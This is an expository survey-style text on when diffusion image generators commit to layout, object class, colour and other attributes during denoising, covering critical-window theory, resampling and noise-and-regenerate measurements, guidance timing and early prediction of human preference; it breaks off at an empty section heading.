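Real images fall into many groups, which contain subgroups. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, study this case using the noise-and-regenerate test. Adding a little noise to a picture of a brown cat and regenerating it should give another brown cat. More noise should give a cat of any colour, and still more should give any image at all. Their theorem locates the middle range of noise levels, where the new images look like random cats.

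The lower end of that range is the noise level at which noisy images of brown cats become hard to distinguish from those of cats in general. The upper end is the level at which noisy images of cats begin to overlap with those of other things. If the groups are normally distributed, the lower end in τ depends on the logarithm of the largest distance between brown cats and other cats, and the upper end on the logarithm of the smallest distance between cats and non-cats. The logarithms come from the time scale, since τ is roughly the logarithm of t/(1 − t). Groups twice as far apart need about twice as much noise, relative to the image, to blur together.

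Li and Chen illustrate this with four groups on a line, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, each with a spread of 1. They add noise to samples from the group at −14,900 and then regenerate them. According to their formulas, the regenerated samples stay in that group when the noise-to-image ratio is below about 13, come from either of the two left-hand groups when it is between about 2,000 and 3,800, and come from all four when it is above about 300,000. A simulation agreed with these predictions.

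Generation passes through the same ranges in reverse. A run settles first on the left or right pair, then on one group within that pair. Li and Chen prove that the same holds for larger trees, provided the groups get closer together at each level of branching. By the same logic, a model would settle on an animal, then a cat, then a brown cat. They also saw features settle in sequence in Stable Diffusion.

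*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) calls the transition between two such ranges a "critical window", and the term has the same meaning here. For two groups with a spread of 1, centred at −μ and +μ, the paper shows that the window lies around τ = ln‖μ‖. Its width depends on the error allowed but not on the number of dimensions. With ‖μ‖ = 10 and an error setting of 0.1, the paper's formulas put the window between t = 0.995 and t = 0.70. In the earlier table for Λ = 100, which is nearly the same case, most of the change happens in a narrower range, between t = 0.95 and t = 0.83. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting the order of choices than for finding the exact steps at which they happen.

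The earlier theorem required each group to be a single rounded hump (formally, strongly log-concave) with smooth, bounded scores, which the model uses to compute its denoising direction. The 2025 theorem drops these requirements, and its error bound no longer grows with the number of dimensions. It requires only that the corruption happen in stages, each depending on just the previous one, so it also covers language models and masked text. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a separate speciation condition for discrete data.

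The proof compares images of brown cats with images of random cats. Enough noise makes the two sets nearly indistinguishable. Denoising can't make them easier to tell apart, because the denoiser receives only the noisy states. The regenerated images must therefore have nearly the same distribution in both cases.

Now compare the full model with an imaginary one that knows only cats. From noisy random cats, the cats-only model would produce exactly the right distribution of cats. The full model differs from it only by the probability it gives to non-cats, which is small as long as noisy cats still look different from everything else. Putting the two together, the full model turns noisy brown cats into nearly random cats. If the first two sets differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), and cats differ from non-cats by at least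 1 − ε², the final error is at most

ε·(1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is how many times more common non-cats are than cats.

### Safe and unsafe images

The two groups could also be the safe and unsafe images that fit one prompt. The theory then predicts that the more of the picture an unsafe attribute changes, the earlier it will settle. Suppose the safe and unsafe versions of a picture differ only in n pixels, by 0.5 each on a scale from −1 to 1. Half the distance between the two versions is 0.25·√n, which corresponds to √Λ.

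For a nude figure that covers 20,000 pixels and replaces a clothed one, this comes to 35, and the split is at t = 0.97. For a hateful emblem of 12×12 pixels, it is 3, and the split is at t = 0.75. With a shift of 3, a 40-step run reaches t = 0.97 after about 3 steps and t = 0.75 after 20. Contrast matters as well as size, so a vivid small change can settle as early as a faint large one. In practice both choices probably settle later, because the location, pose and lighting are also undecided. For a latent model, the distances have to be measured between latents, and they may be quite different.

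Rarity delays commitment to the unsafe outcome. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a state will lead to an unsafe image are the odds before generation multiplied by the evidence in the state. If 1 image in 100 is unsafe, the evidence first has to overcome odds of 99 to 1. For two points, the noise level at which a typical unsafe run has an 11 in 12 chance of staying unsafe works out as follows:

| Share of images that are unsafe | Large difference (Λ = 100 if equally common) | Small difference (Λ = 4 if equally common) |
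|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.48 |

The first drop is noticeable, but making the unsafe outcome another ten times rarer adds little delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the odds. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports a compatible finding for models that learn from unbalanced data, where mild imbalance leaves the timing unchanged to leading order but a severely undersampled class emerges much later in generation.

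Rarity also changes the shape of the transition, because the valley doesn't divide symmetrically when the groups are unequal. By Bozorgnia's formula, a 1% group gets its own peak only at t = 0.83, in a setup where equal groups would split at 0.91. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes the symmetric split as the exception, at least for mixtures on curved spaces. The usual event there is a fold, in which a new balance point appears away from the existing one. *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) analyses the fold for two clusters of any relative size by following the line between their centres.

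Counting how often continuations agree can hide when the model commits. If 99% of images are safe, two random continuations agree 98% of the time even at pure noise, so a safe outcome counts as committed from the first step. Only the few runs that end up unsafe are informative.

When the model commits also depends on the sampler. Bozorgnia proves that with a deterministic sampler, the fraction of starting noises that lead to a class equals that class's share of the images, so if 1% of images are unsafe, 1% of starting noises are bound to produce an unsafe image. With a stochastic sampler, hardly any state at very high noise is more likely to end unsafe than safe.

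Once a state strongly favours one class, that class usually remains the most probable. Bozorgnia shows that if the chance of a class is at least 1 − ε, it remains the most probable for the rest of the run in at least 1 − 2ε of continuations. So if a monitor correctly estimates a 95% chance of an unsafe image, "unsafe" should remain the most probable class for the rest of the run at least 90% of the time.

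### Imperfect denoisers and blurred categories

All of these calculations assume a perfect denoiser. Biroli and colleagues show that a model that fits its finite training set perfectly ends every run on a copy of a training image, in a later transition they call collapse. Avoiding collapse takes either a number of training images that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions or, as in practice, a denoiser that is smoother than the perfect fit. The speciation theory therefore describes an ideal model of the underlying distribution, which a trained network only approximates. *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* (2026) notes that the speciation results don't explain how a network approaches this ideal during training.

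Errors should do the most damage near the split. According to the survey, to first order, a small error in the score moves the speciation time only through its component along the direction in which the state becomes unstable. Bozorgnia finds that an approximate score changes the most probable class mainly for states that were nearly undecided. Biroli and colleagues warn that a smoothed denoiser could produce realistic images of each class in the wrong proportions. Such a model could draw both safe and unsafe images well but produce too many unsafe ones.

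*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes tracking class-conditional entropy in trained models, which can be estimated directly and marks when the model commits to one kind of image.

The assumption of well-separated groups is harder to defend. Nudity and violence come in degrees, and some finished images are borderline. If safe and unsafe images already overlap at t = 0, no noise level meets the theorem's requirement that they be almost completely distinct, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that split. Li and Chen acknowledge the same problem with colour: an orange car should need less added noise to be regenerated as red than as purple, which a theory of separate groups can't describe. The predictions are more credible for a clear alternative, such as a knife or a phone, than for a cutoff on how suggestive an image is.

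### Changing the timing

*Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of guidance when high-dimensional data form two groups. Before the split, the model's outputs with and without the class label differ, so guidance pushes the state towards the requested class faster than the label alone would. After the split, the state already shows the class, so the two outputs agree and the extra push vanishes. Guidance should therefore make the choices it acts on happen earlier, but have little effect on them afterwards.

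In the limit of infinite dimensions, this leaves the final distribution correct. With a finite number of dimensions d, guidance makes the images overshoot the centre of the class and vary too little, though the relative overshoot shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

The team then measured the gap between the two outputs in four image models and found that it rose and later fell, as the theory predicts. In a separate comparison of five models, restricting guidance to a middle interval improved FID from 2.24 to 1.97 for one model trained on ImageNet classes and from 2.23 to 1.69 for another. The three text-to-image models gained little or nothing. One went from 8.6 to 8.58, another went from 5.2 to 5.0, and the third did best with guidance throughout. A likely reason is that a text prompt specifies many attributes, each with its own window, so no single interval suits them all.

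*Geometric Decomposition of Generative Feature Shift with an Application to Classifier-Free Guidance Scheduling* (2026) directly compared applying guidance during the first five and the last five updates of a middle range of noise levels, using the same prompts, seeds and guidance strength. For each of the 40 prompts, a detector found the requested objects more often with early guidance.

A prompt that names the class already determines the choice that the two-group theory describes. The model still has to settle whatever the prompt leaves open, such as whether the man at the bus stop holds a knife. Guidance towards the prompt should have little effect on when the model settles these choices, unless the prompt makes one outcome more likely.

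Changing the noising process also moves the transition. In *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance*, Lu and Tang (2026) add a rotation to the process that leaves the final noise distribution unchanged. A suitable rotation makes speciation happen sooner, as they measure time, but does not affect collapse, which depends on how fast the process shrinks volumes overall. They tested this only on mixtures of normal distributions.

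Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and Chen (2026), in *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models*, study two outputs generated together, such as a video and its soundtrack. Linking the outputs makes their shared content settle earlier than the differences between them. The team calls the interval between these two events the synchronization gap, and it depends on the strength of the link. In that interval, the outputs can agree on the general content and still end up out of sync. The team found such a gap in a resampling test on pairs of handwritten digits, although they linked the pairs through the injected noise and left the network unchanged.

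## Measuring when layout, objects and style are fixed

The theory so far describes a perfect denoiser, so researchers need experiments to find when each attribute settles in a trained, imperfect model. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the background of a car picture settles within roughly the first 4% of the steps, while the apparent gender of a person in a portrait takes about 20%. Results like these depend heavily on the test and on how the researchers count time.

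### The procedure

A full measurement has seven steps:

1. Name the attribute as a choice between listed outcomes, and pick a classifier that sorts finished images into them.
2. Choose a sampler, and keep the prompt, guidance and number of steps the same throughout.
3. Generate an image and save the unfinished state at a grid of noise levels.
4. Continue each saved state to a finished image many times, with fresh noise each time.
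5. Classify the finished images and compute how often they agree.
6. Subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce.
7. Report the result by noise level, and repeat for many starting images.

Classifier errors limit the measured agreement between continuations. If the classifier mislabels 5% of images at random, two continuations that share the attribute get the same label only 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. That is below a cut-off of 11 in 12 (91.7%), so on average the attribute would never count as committed, even in a nearly finished image.

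Agreement in step 5 can mean the share of continuations that match the original image, or the share of pairs of continuations that match each other. If 90% of the continuations from a state contain a knife, and the original does too, the first figure is 90% and the second is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. With a perfect model and a stochastic sampler, the two are equal when averaged over many runs, because the original image is drawn at random from the same distribution as the continuations.

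For step 6, suppose the outcomes make up shares p₁, p₂ and so on of all images for the prompt. Two unrelated images then agree with probability C = p₁² + p₂² + …, and an observed agreement A can be rescaled as

corrected agreement = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when continuations agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they all agree. An observed agreement of 84% gives a score of 0.68 if two outcomes are equally common, but only 0.50 if they are split 80 to 20. For a rare outcome such as an unsafe image, it is better to start only from originals that have it, because chance agreement is then the outcome's share of all images, which is close to zero.

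### How many continuations to run

If a fraction p of continuations have the attribute, the standard error of an estimate from n continuations is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near p = 0.5, 50 continuations give a standard error of 0.071 and 200 give 0.035. Near p = 0.9, the figures are 0.042 and 0.021. Small counts can mislead. If the true share is 80%, at least 11 of 12 continuations will still agree 27% of the time. Khilar's extra condition, that the continuations also agree at every lower noise level, reduces this risk.

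Continuing the same state more times doesn't show how much images differ from one another. Suppose the share of continuations with the attribute averages 0.5 across states at some noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 200 continuations in total, 4 states continued 50 times each give a standard error of 0.15 for the average, while 50 states continued 4 times each give 0.05. Describing the model therefore calls for many states, though repeating one state many times is useful for studying that run.

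### From timesteps to noise levels

Older models label noise levels with timesteps, usually from 0 for the finished image to 1,000 for the noisiest state. A schedule fixed before training determines how much noise each timestep stands for. With the formula t = b/(a + b) from earlier, three common schedules convert as follows:

| Timestep (of 1,000) | Linear schedule | Cosine schedule | Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 |
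|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 600 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 700 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 900 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Timestep 600 can therefore mean a noise level anywhere from 0.58 to 0.86. The Stable Diffusion column stops at 0.94 because the model's developers never trained the network on anything noisier. A run still starts from pure noise, which the network treats as if it were at 0.94. The noise levels below assume each model's usual schedule.

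### Three tests

Resampling, the procedure above, measures commitment most directly, but it needs a stochastic sampler and a saved state from the original run.

Each repeat of the noise-and-regenerate test starts from a different noisy version of the finished image, so the outcomes vary even if the sampler is deterministic. The test averages over all the paths the model could have taken to that image, whereas resampling follows only one.

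Li and Chen expect noise-and-regenerate to put an attribute's threshold at a lower noise level than resampling does, because the added noise could itself change the attribute. As explained earlier, the two tests should agree on average for a perfect model and a stochastic sampler. A lower threshold from noise-and-regenerate would therefore suggest that the model is imperfect, the sampler injects too little noise, or the run was unusual.

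Switching to a second prompt partway through generation tests whether an attribute can still change. The result depends on guidance strength and on how much the two prompts differ. A useful comparison is a run that starts from the same noise and uses the second prompt at every step, because the model may render that prompt poorly even then.

A related test is to remove the prompt partway through generation and let the model finish without one. If the image still comes out as usual, the intermediate state must already contain what the prompt contributed. A new prompt might still change attributes that persist in this test.

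### When the kind of image settles

Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, ran the resampling test while trying to trace generated images back to the training images that influenced them. Their first model generates 32×32 images like those in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as horses, ships and trucks. For one picture of a horse, they continued the unfinished states and used a classifier to measure the share of results that were horses. The share rose steeply between timesteps 650 and 500 (t = 0.89 to t = 0.77). In further examples, three classifiers with different training showed the same abrupt rise, so the rise is unlikely to be a quirk of one classifier.

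Around timestep 575, when horses began to appear among the continuations, the traced training images that most pushed the model towards its result also began to show horses. After timestep 500, the images that most pushed it away began to show horses too. This makes sense if the model had settled on a horse by then, since the remaining alternatives were other horses.

Biroli and colleagues' formula predicts 0.80 for CIFAR-10, which is within the range from 0.89 to 0.77. The match is encouraging, though their figure was for a model trained on only two of the ten classes.

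Georgiev and colleagues then tested Stable Diffusion 2 with the prompt "A woman sitting on a unique chair beside a vase". They used 300 steps and 60 continuations per step, and compared pairs of descriptions such as "white blouse" and "dark blouse". They labelled each result with CLIP, a network that scores how well a caption fits an image. Different features appeared at different times, but each usually appeared within a short interval. With 60 continuations, the standard error of a proportion near one half is about 0.065, which is small enough to detect a sudden change in that proportion. One weakness of forcing a choice between two captions is that an image in which the blouse is hidden or green still counts as one of the two.

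Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, applied noise-and-regenerate to 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of the 1,000 classes. They regenerated the pictures from different noise levels with a 256×256 model that receives no class label. They then fed each original and its regenerated version into an image classifier and compared its internal activity for the two pictures, layer by layer. The classifier's first layers respond to local features such as edges and patches of colour, and its final output represents the class.

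The similarity of the final outputs dropped sharply around timestep 500, or t = 0.77 if the model used the linear schedule, while the similarity of the first layers declined smoothly over the whole range. Beyond the drop, the first layers became the closer match to the original. For example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, or a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another example, the armrests of a sofa took the shape of a car's headlights.

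In 2020, Ho and colleagues observed that only large-scale features of face images survive heavy noise. This early and influential observation suggested that generation runs from coarse to fine. Sclocchi and colleagues dispute that simple order because parts of an object can survive noise that erases the object's identity.

The finding conflicts less with the frequency account than it might seem to, because "low-level" here refers to a position in a hierarchy of parts, not directly to spatial frequency. A headlight in a close-up of a car is a fairly large bright shape, so its outline can survive a lot of noise. The outline can therefore be settled before it is clear whether the shape belongs to a car or a sofa, which depends on the rest of the picture.

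### Cars and portraits in Stable Diffusion

Li and Chen used noise-and-regenerate to compare several attributes in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of a brightly coloured car in an empty street, using 500 steps for each. They then added 350 to 490 steps of noise to the pictures, regenerated them, and had CLIP label the setting (city, road or field), the car's size (big, medium or small) and its colour (black/white, pale or bright).

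As the added noise increased from 480 to 490 steps, the share of pictures that kept their setting fell by 25 percentage points. Agreement on size fell by 15 points between 470 and 490 steps. Colour changed more gradually, mostly between 450 and 470. In a normal run, the car's setting and size therefore settle first and its colour shortly afterwards, as Li and Chen's theory of nested groups suggests.

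The evidence for this order is moderately strong. With 250 pictures, each share has a standard error of about 0.03, so drops of 15 and 25 points are unlikely to be sampling noise. But Li and Chen plot raw agreement with no correction for chance, and the prompt specifies a bright car in a street. Many unrelated pictures would share those labels, which shrinks the visible drop and makes it harder to locate. The windows are also very close together, at t = 0.92 to 0.93 for the setting and t = 0.89 to 0.91 for the colour.

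In a second experiment, Li and Chen looked for a moment when a biased model could be steered towards more varied results. They generated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and had CLIP label each as male or female. As the added noise rose from 80 to 84 steps out of 100, agreement fell from over 80% to about 50%. That places the window for steering at t = 0.84 to 0.86, later in generation than anything in the car experiment.

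If the two gender labels were equally common, chance agreement would be about 50%. An agreement of 80% would then be 0.6 after correcting for chance, so gender was still far from fixed at t = 0.84. Nearly all continuations probably agree only at somewhat lower noise.

Li and Chen also turned the test into a privacy attack. A model should regenerate an image more faithfully if it was trained on that image, so a small average distance between an image and its regenerated copies suggests that the image was in the training data. They tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 model, using 1,000 training images and 1,000 others, and regenerated each image ten times. The attack scored 0.66 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, while two existing attacks scored 0.88 and 0.91. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it identified 23 training images, including 11 that both existing attacks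 missed.

### Changing or withdrawing the prompt

*Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) divides a run into three intervals and uses a different noun in each. In one example, the prompt was "Two balls on the street" in the first interval, and "balls" was replaced by a word for mugs or pyramids in the second and by a word for a material or texture in the third. The finished picture had the layout and background of the ball picture, the shapes of the second noun and the surface of the third. This order agrees with the frequency account. However, the method changes only part of the text signal and keeps the rest from the original prompt, so a complete change of prompt could have a stronger effect later in the run.

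Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, examined cross-attention, the part of the network that links positions in the image to words in the prompt. In a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the cross-attention map for each word already had roughly the outline of the finished object after about ten steps, at t = 0.84.

They also changed the network's text input. The text encoder adds a marker to the end of each prompt, which carries a summary of everything before it. The team combined the words of one prompt with the end marker of another, and the images usually resembled the prompt that supplied the marker, especially in shape. This happened even when the team switched back to the first prompt's own marker after the first few steps, so the later steps could not undo the early choice of object.

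In their largest experiment, the team used 30,000 captions and withdrew the prompt for the last part of each run. They used CLIP similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, to compare each result with the normal image from the same starting noise. Withdrawing the prompt for the whole run gave 0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.52 for PixArt-Alpha, a transformer model, so these values serve as the chance level.

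| Steps without the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5: noise level at withdrawal | Similarity | PixArt-Alpha: noise level at withdrawal | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 of 50 | 0.54 | 0.996 | 0.67 | 0.935 |
| Last 30 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.971 | 0.86 | 0.744 |
| Last 40 of 50 | 0.84 | 0.838 | 0.96 | 0.643 |

The transformer PixArt-Alpha appears to need the prompt for many more steps than Stable Diffusion, mostly because their noise schedules differ. Withdrawing the prompt for the last 30 steps lowers the similarity to 0.744 for PixArt-Alpha and 0.971 for Stable Diffusion, but those steps begin at different noise levels. When the prompt is withdrawn at t = 0.84, Stable Diffusion scores 0.838, which is much closer to PixArt-Alpha's 0.744 at t = 0.86.

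The sampler also affects the score. With a different sampler and 25 steps, PixArt-Alpha scored 0.911 without the prompt in the last 15 steps, the same share as 30 of 50. These results give little reason to think that being a transformer makes a model settle its content later.

The team proposes dropping the prompt for some steps to save computation, since the network then runs once per step instead of twice. The paper's text reports a 27% saving for 20 steps without the prompt, but its table lists 18% for 20 steps and 27% for 30.

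Some attributes stay changeable after the overall look has formed. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) changes the lettering in images from Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL and DeepFloyd IF by replacing the text signal in selected attention layers with that of a prompt asking for different words. Up to an optimum step, starting the replacement later preserved more of the original picture and brought the lettering closer to the new words. This fits the earlier point that legible text depends on fine detail.

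Style can also change late. *TRACE* (2026), a method for repainting a picture in another style, starts from a noise level of 0.7 on its own scale. Above that level, the clean-image previews are ambiguous and objects may change. At much lower levels, the style can't change much.

### Newer transformers, few-step models and video

In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) measured three recent transformer models, each generating 1024×1024 images in 50 steps. At every step they used CLIP to score how well the clean-image estimate matched the prompt. The score rose steeply and then levelled off. They located the bend after 11% of the run for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. With a shift of 3, these shares correspond to t = 0.96, 0.95 and 0.92.

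Yu and Lu describe this as the step at which the model "fixes" its objects and their arrangement, but they measured only what is readable at that step. They did not restart generation from that point and count the outcomes. A general match with the prompt also does not show that the arrangement is fixed, since many arrangements can fit the same words.

The exact position of the bend is also somewhat arbitrary, because Yu and Lu define it as the point of greatest curvature, which depends on the units of the score. For example, if a similarity score rises by 0.1 in total and approaches its limit exponentially, with a time constant of 5% of the run, the greatest curvature comes after 5% of the run when the score is a fraction and after 28% when it is a percentage. The differences between the three models are more informative than the individual figures, though a model whose score rises further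 would also get a later bend.

Yu and Lu examined individual attributes more directly in FLUX.2-dev. They generated 64 images for each of 10 difficult prompts, recorded activity inside the network at steps 3, 7, 14 and 21, and looked for differences between runs that ended with a correct image and runs that did not. The difference was largest at step 3 for positions and clearest at step 7 for the number of objects. It became widespread from step 7 onwards for attributes such as colour and material. This order, with position before colour, resembles Li and Chen's results with an older model and a different test, but ten prompts are too few to establish it firmly.

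The order of settling therefore seems to carry over from older models better than the step numbers do. In a model with very few steps, even the order may not be observable. A four-step run with a shift of 3 drops to t = 0.90 in its first step. If its windows matched those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the setting and size of a car would both settle in that step, with no saved state between them to show which settled first.

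The flat-colour argument suggests that in video, anything constant across frames should settle at even higher noise, because the network can average over the frames. If 16 latent frames share the same background, the equivalent shift is √16 = 4, which moves t = 0.92 to t = 0.98. This averaging doesn't help with motion, so motion may settle later than the scene.

### Whether all regions settle together

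Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, examined which parts of an image change together. They regenerated 344 ImageNet pictures 128 times each from every noise level tested. They divided each picture into a 7×7 grid of patches and measured how far each patch's CLIP embedding moved from the original. They then calculated how strongly the changes in different patches were correlated.

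A susceptibility summarises the result. It is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of patches, including each patch with itself, divided by the sum of the patches' variances. It equals 1 if every patch changes independently, 5 if the patches change in blocks of five, and 49 if all 49 change together, so it is roughly the number of patches in a typical block.

The susceptibility peaked at 0.6 to 0.7 of the full noising time, where the class of the image also changes. With less noise, only small groups of patches changed together. Above the peak, the correlation between patches fell again. Large parts of the image therefore depend on the same undecided choice near the class transition, and the remaining choices become more local as the noise falls.

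The frequency account alone doesn't predict such a peak. When the team repeated the analysis on random patterns with a power-law spectrum like that of photographs but no objects, the correlated regions kept growing with the noise until the end. The peak is therefore evidence that objects and their parts affect the timing, in addition to spatial frequency.

*Asynchronous Denoising Diffusion Models for Aligning Text-to-Image Generation* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that makes regions of an image settle at different times. It uses cross-attention to find the regions that show the objects in the prompt, and removes noise there more slowly than in the background, so the objects take shape in surroundings that are already fairly clear. Halfway through a run of Stable Diffusion 2.1, a region chosen from the start is at timestep 750 (t = 0.80) and the background is at 500 (t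 = 0.62).

On prompts for animals doing human activities, this raised the average ImageReward score from 0.75 to 0.92. But a control that used the slower schedule for the whole image reached 0.85, so about 60% of the gain came from the schedule alone. On GenEval prompts, the slower schedule accounted for only about a third of the gain. Giving regions different timing therefore also seems to help the model follow the prompt. The experiment doesn't show when regions settle in an ordinary run, because the method imposes the difference in timing. Running the resampling test and computing agreement separately for each patch could show this.

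### Comparing the results

In this table, each range measured by noise-and-regenerate or resampling covers the levels where agreement changes most. Each range measured by prompt withdrawal runs from a level where removing the prompt clearly changes the image to one where it has little effect.

| Attribute | Model | Test | Share of steps done | Noise level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting of a car | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Noise-and-regenerate | 2–4% | 0.92–0.93 | Li and Chen |
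| Size of a car | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Noise-and-regenerate | 2–6% | 0.91–0.93 | Li and Chen |
| Colour of a car | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Noise-and-regenerate | 6–10% | 0.89–0.91 | Li and Chen |
| Gender in a portrait | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Noise-and-regenerate | 16–20% | 0.84–0.86 | Li and Chen |
| Being a horse | CIFAR-10 model | Resampling | 35–50% | 0.77–0.89 | Georgiev and colleagues |
| ImageNet class | 256×256 model | Noise-and-regenerate | about 50% | about 0.77 | Sclocchi and colleagues |
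| Largest blocks of patches | ImageNet model | Noise-and-regenerate | 30–40% | 0.86–0.92 if linear, 0.58–0.66 if cosine | Sclocchi and colleagues, follow-up |
| Content from the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Prompt withdrawal | 20–40% | 0.70–0.84 | Yi and colleagues |
| Content from the prompt | PixArt-Alpha | Prompt withdrawal | 40–60% | 0.67–0.86 | Yi and colleagues |
| Match with the prompt | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP on the estimate (readable) | 11% | about 0.96 | Yu and Lu |
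| Match with the prompt | Qwen-Image-2512 | CLIP on the estimate (readable) | 14% | about 0.95 | Yu and Lu |
| Match with the prompt | FLUX.2-dev | CLIP on the estimate (readable) | 21% | about 0.92 | Yu and Lu |

Several disagreements in the "share of steps" column arise mostly because models move through the noise levels at different rates. Stable Diffusion 2.1 reaches t = 0.92 after 4% of its steps, while a newer model with a shift of 3 reaches it after 21%. FLUX.2-dev and the older model form their layouts at about the same noise level, even though FLUX.2-dev appears to do so five times as late when measured by share of steps. The two tests differ, however, since one measures what is readable and the other measures what survives added noise.

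The two ImageNet results also look inconsistent, at half of the noising time in one paper and 0.6 to 0.7 in the other. The models may have used different schedules, but converting the results under either schedule in the table doesn't make them agree. One paper also measures how well the class survives, while the other measures how strongly the patches change together, and these measures need not show a transition at exactly the same noise level.

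The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results probably differ because many ImageNet classes are more alike. CIFAR-10 has classes such as horses and trucks, whereas many ImageNet classes are breeds of dog. Changing one breed into another takes less noise, which lowers the average ImageNet transition, even though ImageNet's larger images should raise it.

The difference between the car's setting and the technician's gender probably reflects a real difference in timing, because both results come from the same model, test and labelling network. However, the prompts and the number of steps also differed.

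### How these measurements go wrong

The easiest mistake is to run a classifier on the blurry clean-image estimate. Classifiers trained on sharp images often give the same default answer, such as "no knife", for any blurry image. A warning sign is that nearly all states at high noise get the same label, whatever the final images contain. The apparent agreement is then close to 100% at high noise, falls in the middle of the run as real differences become visible, and may rise again. Classifying finished continuations avoids the problem. Researchers who want to study the estimate itself need to report the classifier's accuracy at each noise level.

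Unless the measurement is corrected for chance agreement, the curve stays well above zero, even at pure noise. Running the test at t = 1 shows this, because any agreement there comes from the prompt and from what the model tends to generate.

A researcher can test whether a readable attribute is also committed by taking the states where a detector is most confident and continuing each with fresh noise. If the detector predicts a knife but a quarter of the continuations lack one, the knife is not yet committed. A safety system that stops flagged runs prevents nearly certain harmful images if the flagged attribute is committed, but otherwise it may discard many images that would have been harmless.

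## Predicting human preference from an unfinished image

Whether people will like an image is harder to predict than whether it shows a horse, because it depends on layout, match with the prompt and fine detail, which settle at different times. Even so, a model can predict preference clearly better than chance when the state is still four fifths noise (t = 0.8). Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, built a small add-on for image generators that picked the image people preferred in 68.3% of pairs at that point. HPSv3, a strong reward model, reached 74.8% on the finished images. Guessing would score 50%, so the add-on's lead over chance was about three quarters of HPSv3's.

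### Two ways to score an unfinished image

The simplest method is to decode the clean-image estimate into pixels and give it to an ordinary reward model. This needs no new training, but at high noise the estimate is blurry. Reward models are trained on sharp images, and *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) describes their scores for blurry ones as unreliable. An earlier training method that used decoded estimates avoided the problem by using only states at timestep 750 or below (t ≤ 0.80 in Stable Diffusion).

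How early this method becomes useful seems to depend on the reward model. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested it after 20% of the steps with BLIP-ITM, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. According to the paper's supplement, the early and final scores had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.52 (1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation). *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) found that the correlation rose quickly and stayed high in three image models. It was higher for ImageReward than for HPS at most steps.

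The alternative is to train a small network, called a probe, on the generator's internal activations instead of the picture. Activations are the numbers the generator's layers compute while denoising. Because the generator has learned to process noisy input, its activations can still be informative when the decoded estimate is blurry. *Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) uses the generator's cross-attention map for each word of the prompt. In one of its examples, the map for "building blocks" was spread thinly over the picture at step 5 of 25, and the finished image had no building blocks.

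A probe can't recover what the noise has hidden, and at high noise even its training labels become doubtful. Suppose people chose an image for its beautiful texture, although the other followed the prompt better. At t = 0.8 the texture is gone, and what remains favours the image they rejected. The 2025 paper found that such conflicts are common in Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of human choices. In over 70% of pairs, the winner scored lower than the loser on an aesthetic measure or on CLIP's measure of prompt match. To train its probe, the Latent Reward Model (LRM), the team therefore kept only 168,539 of 511,840 pairs, mostly those where the winner was ahead or close on every measure. This makes the labels more consistent but also removes many of the trade-offs that people make.

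Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, instead tell the training procedure to expect less certainty at high noise. Their model, DiNa-LRM, gives each noisy image a score r, and the probability that people prefer image a to image b is

P = Φ((r_a − r_b) / √(2·(2t² + 0.01)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score gap of 0.5 means near certainty at t = 0, a 73% chance at t = 0.4 and a 62% chance at t = 0.8. A mistake on a very noisy pair therefore disturbs the training less. Compared with a fixed uncertainty, this raised average accuracy from 70.7% to 71.5%.

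### How Latent Reward Registers work

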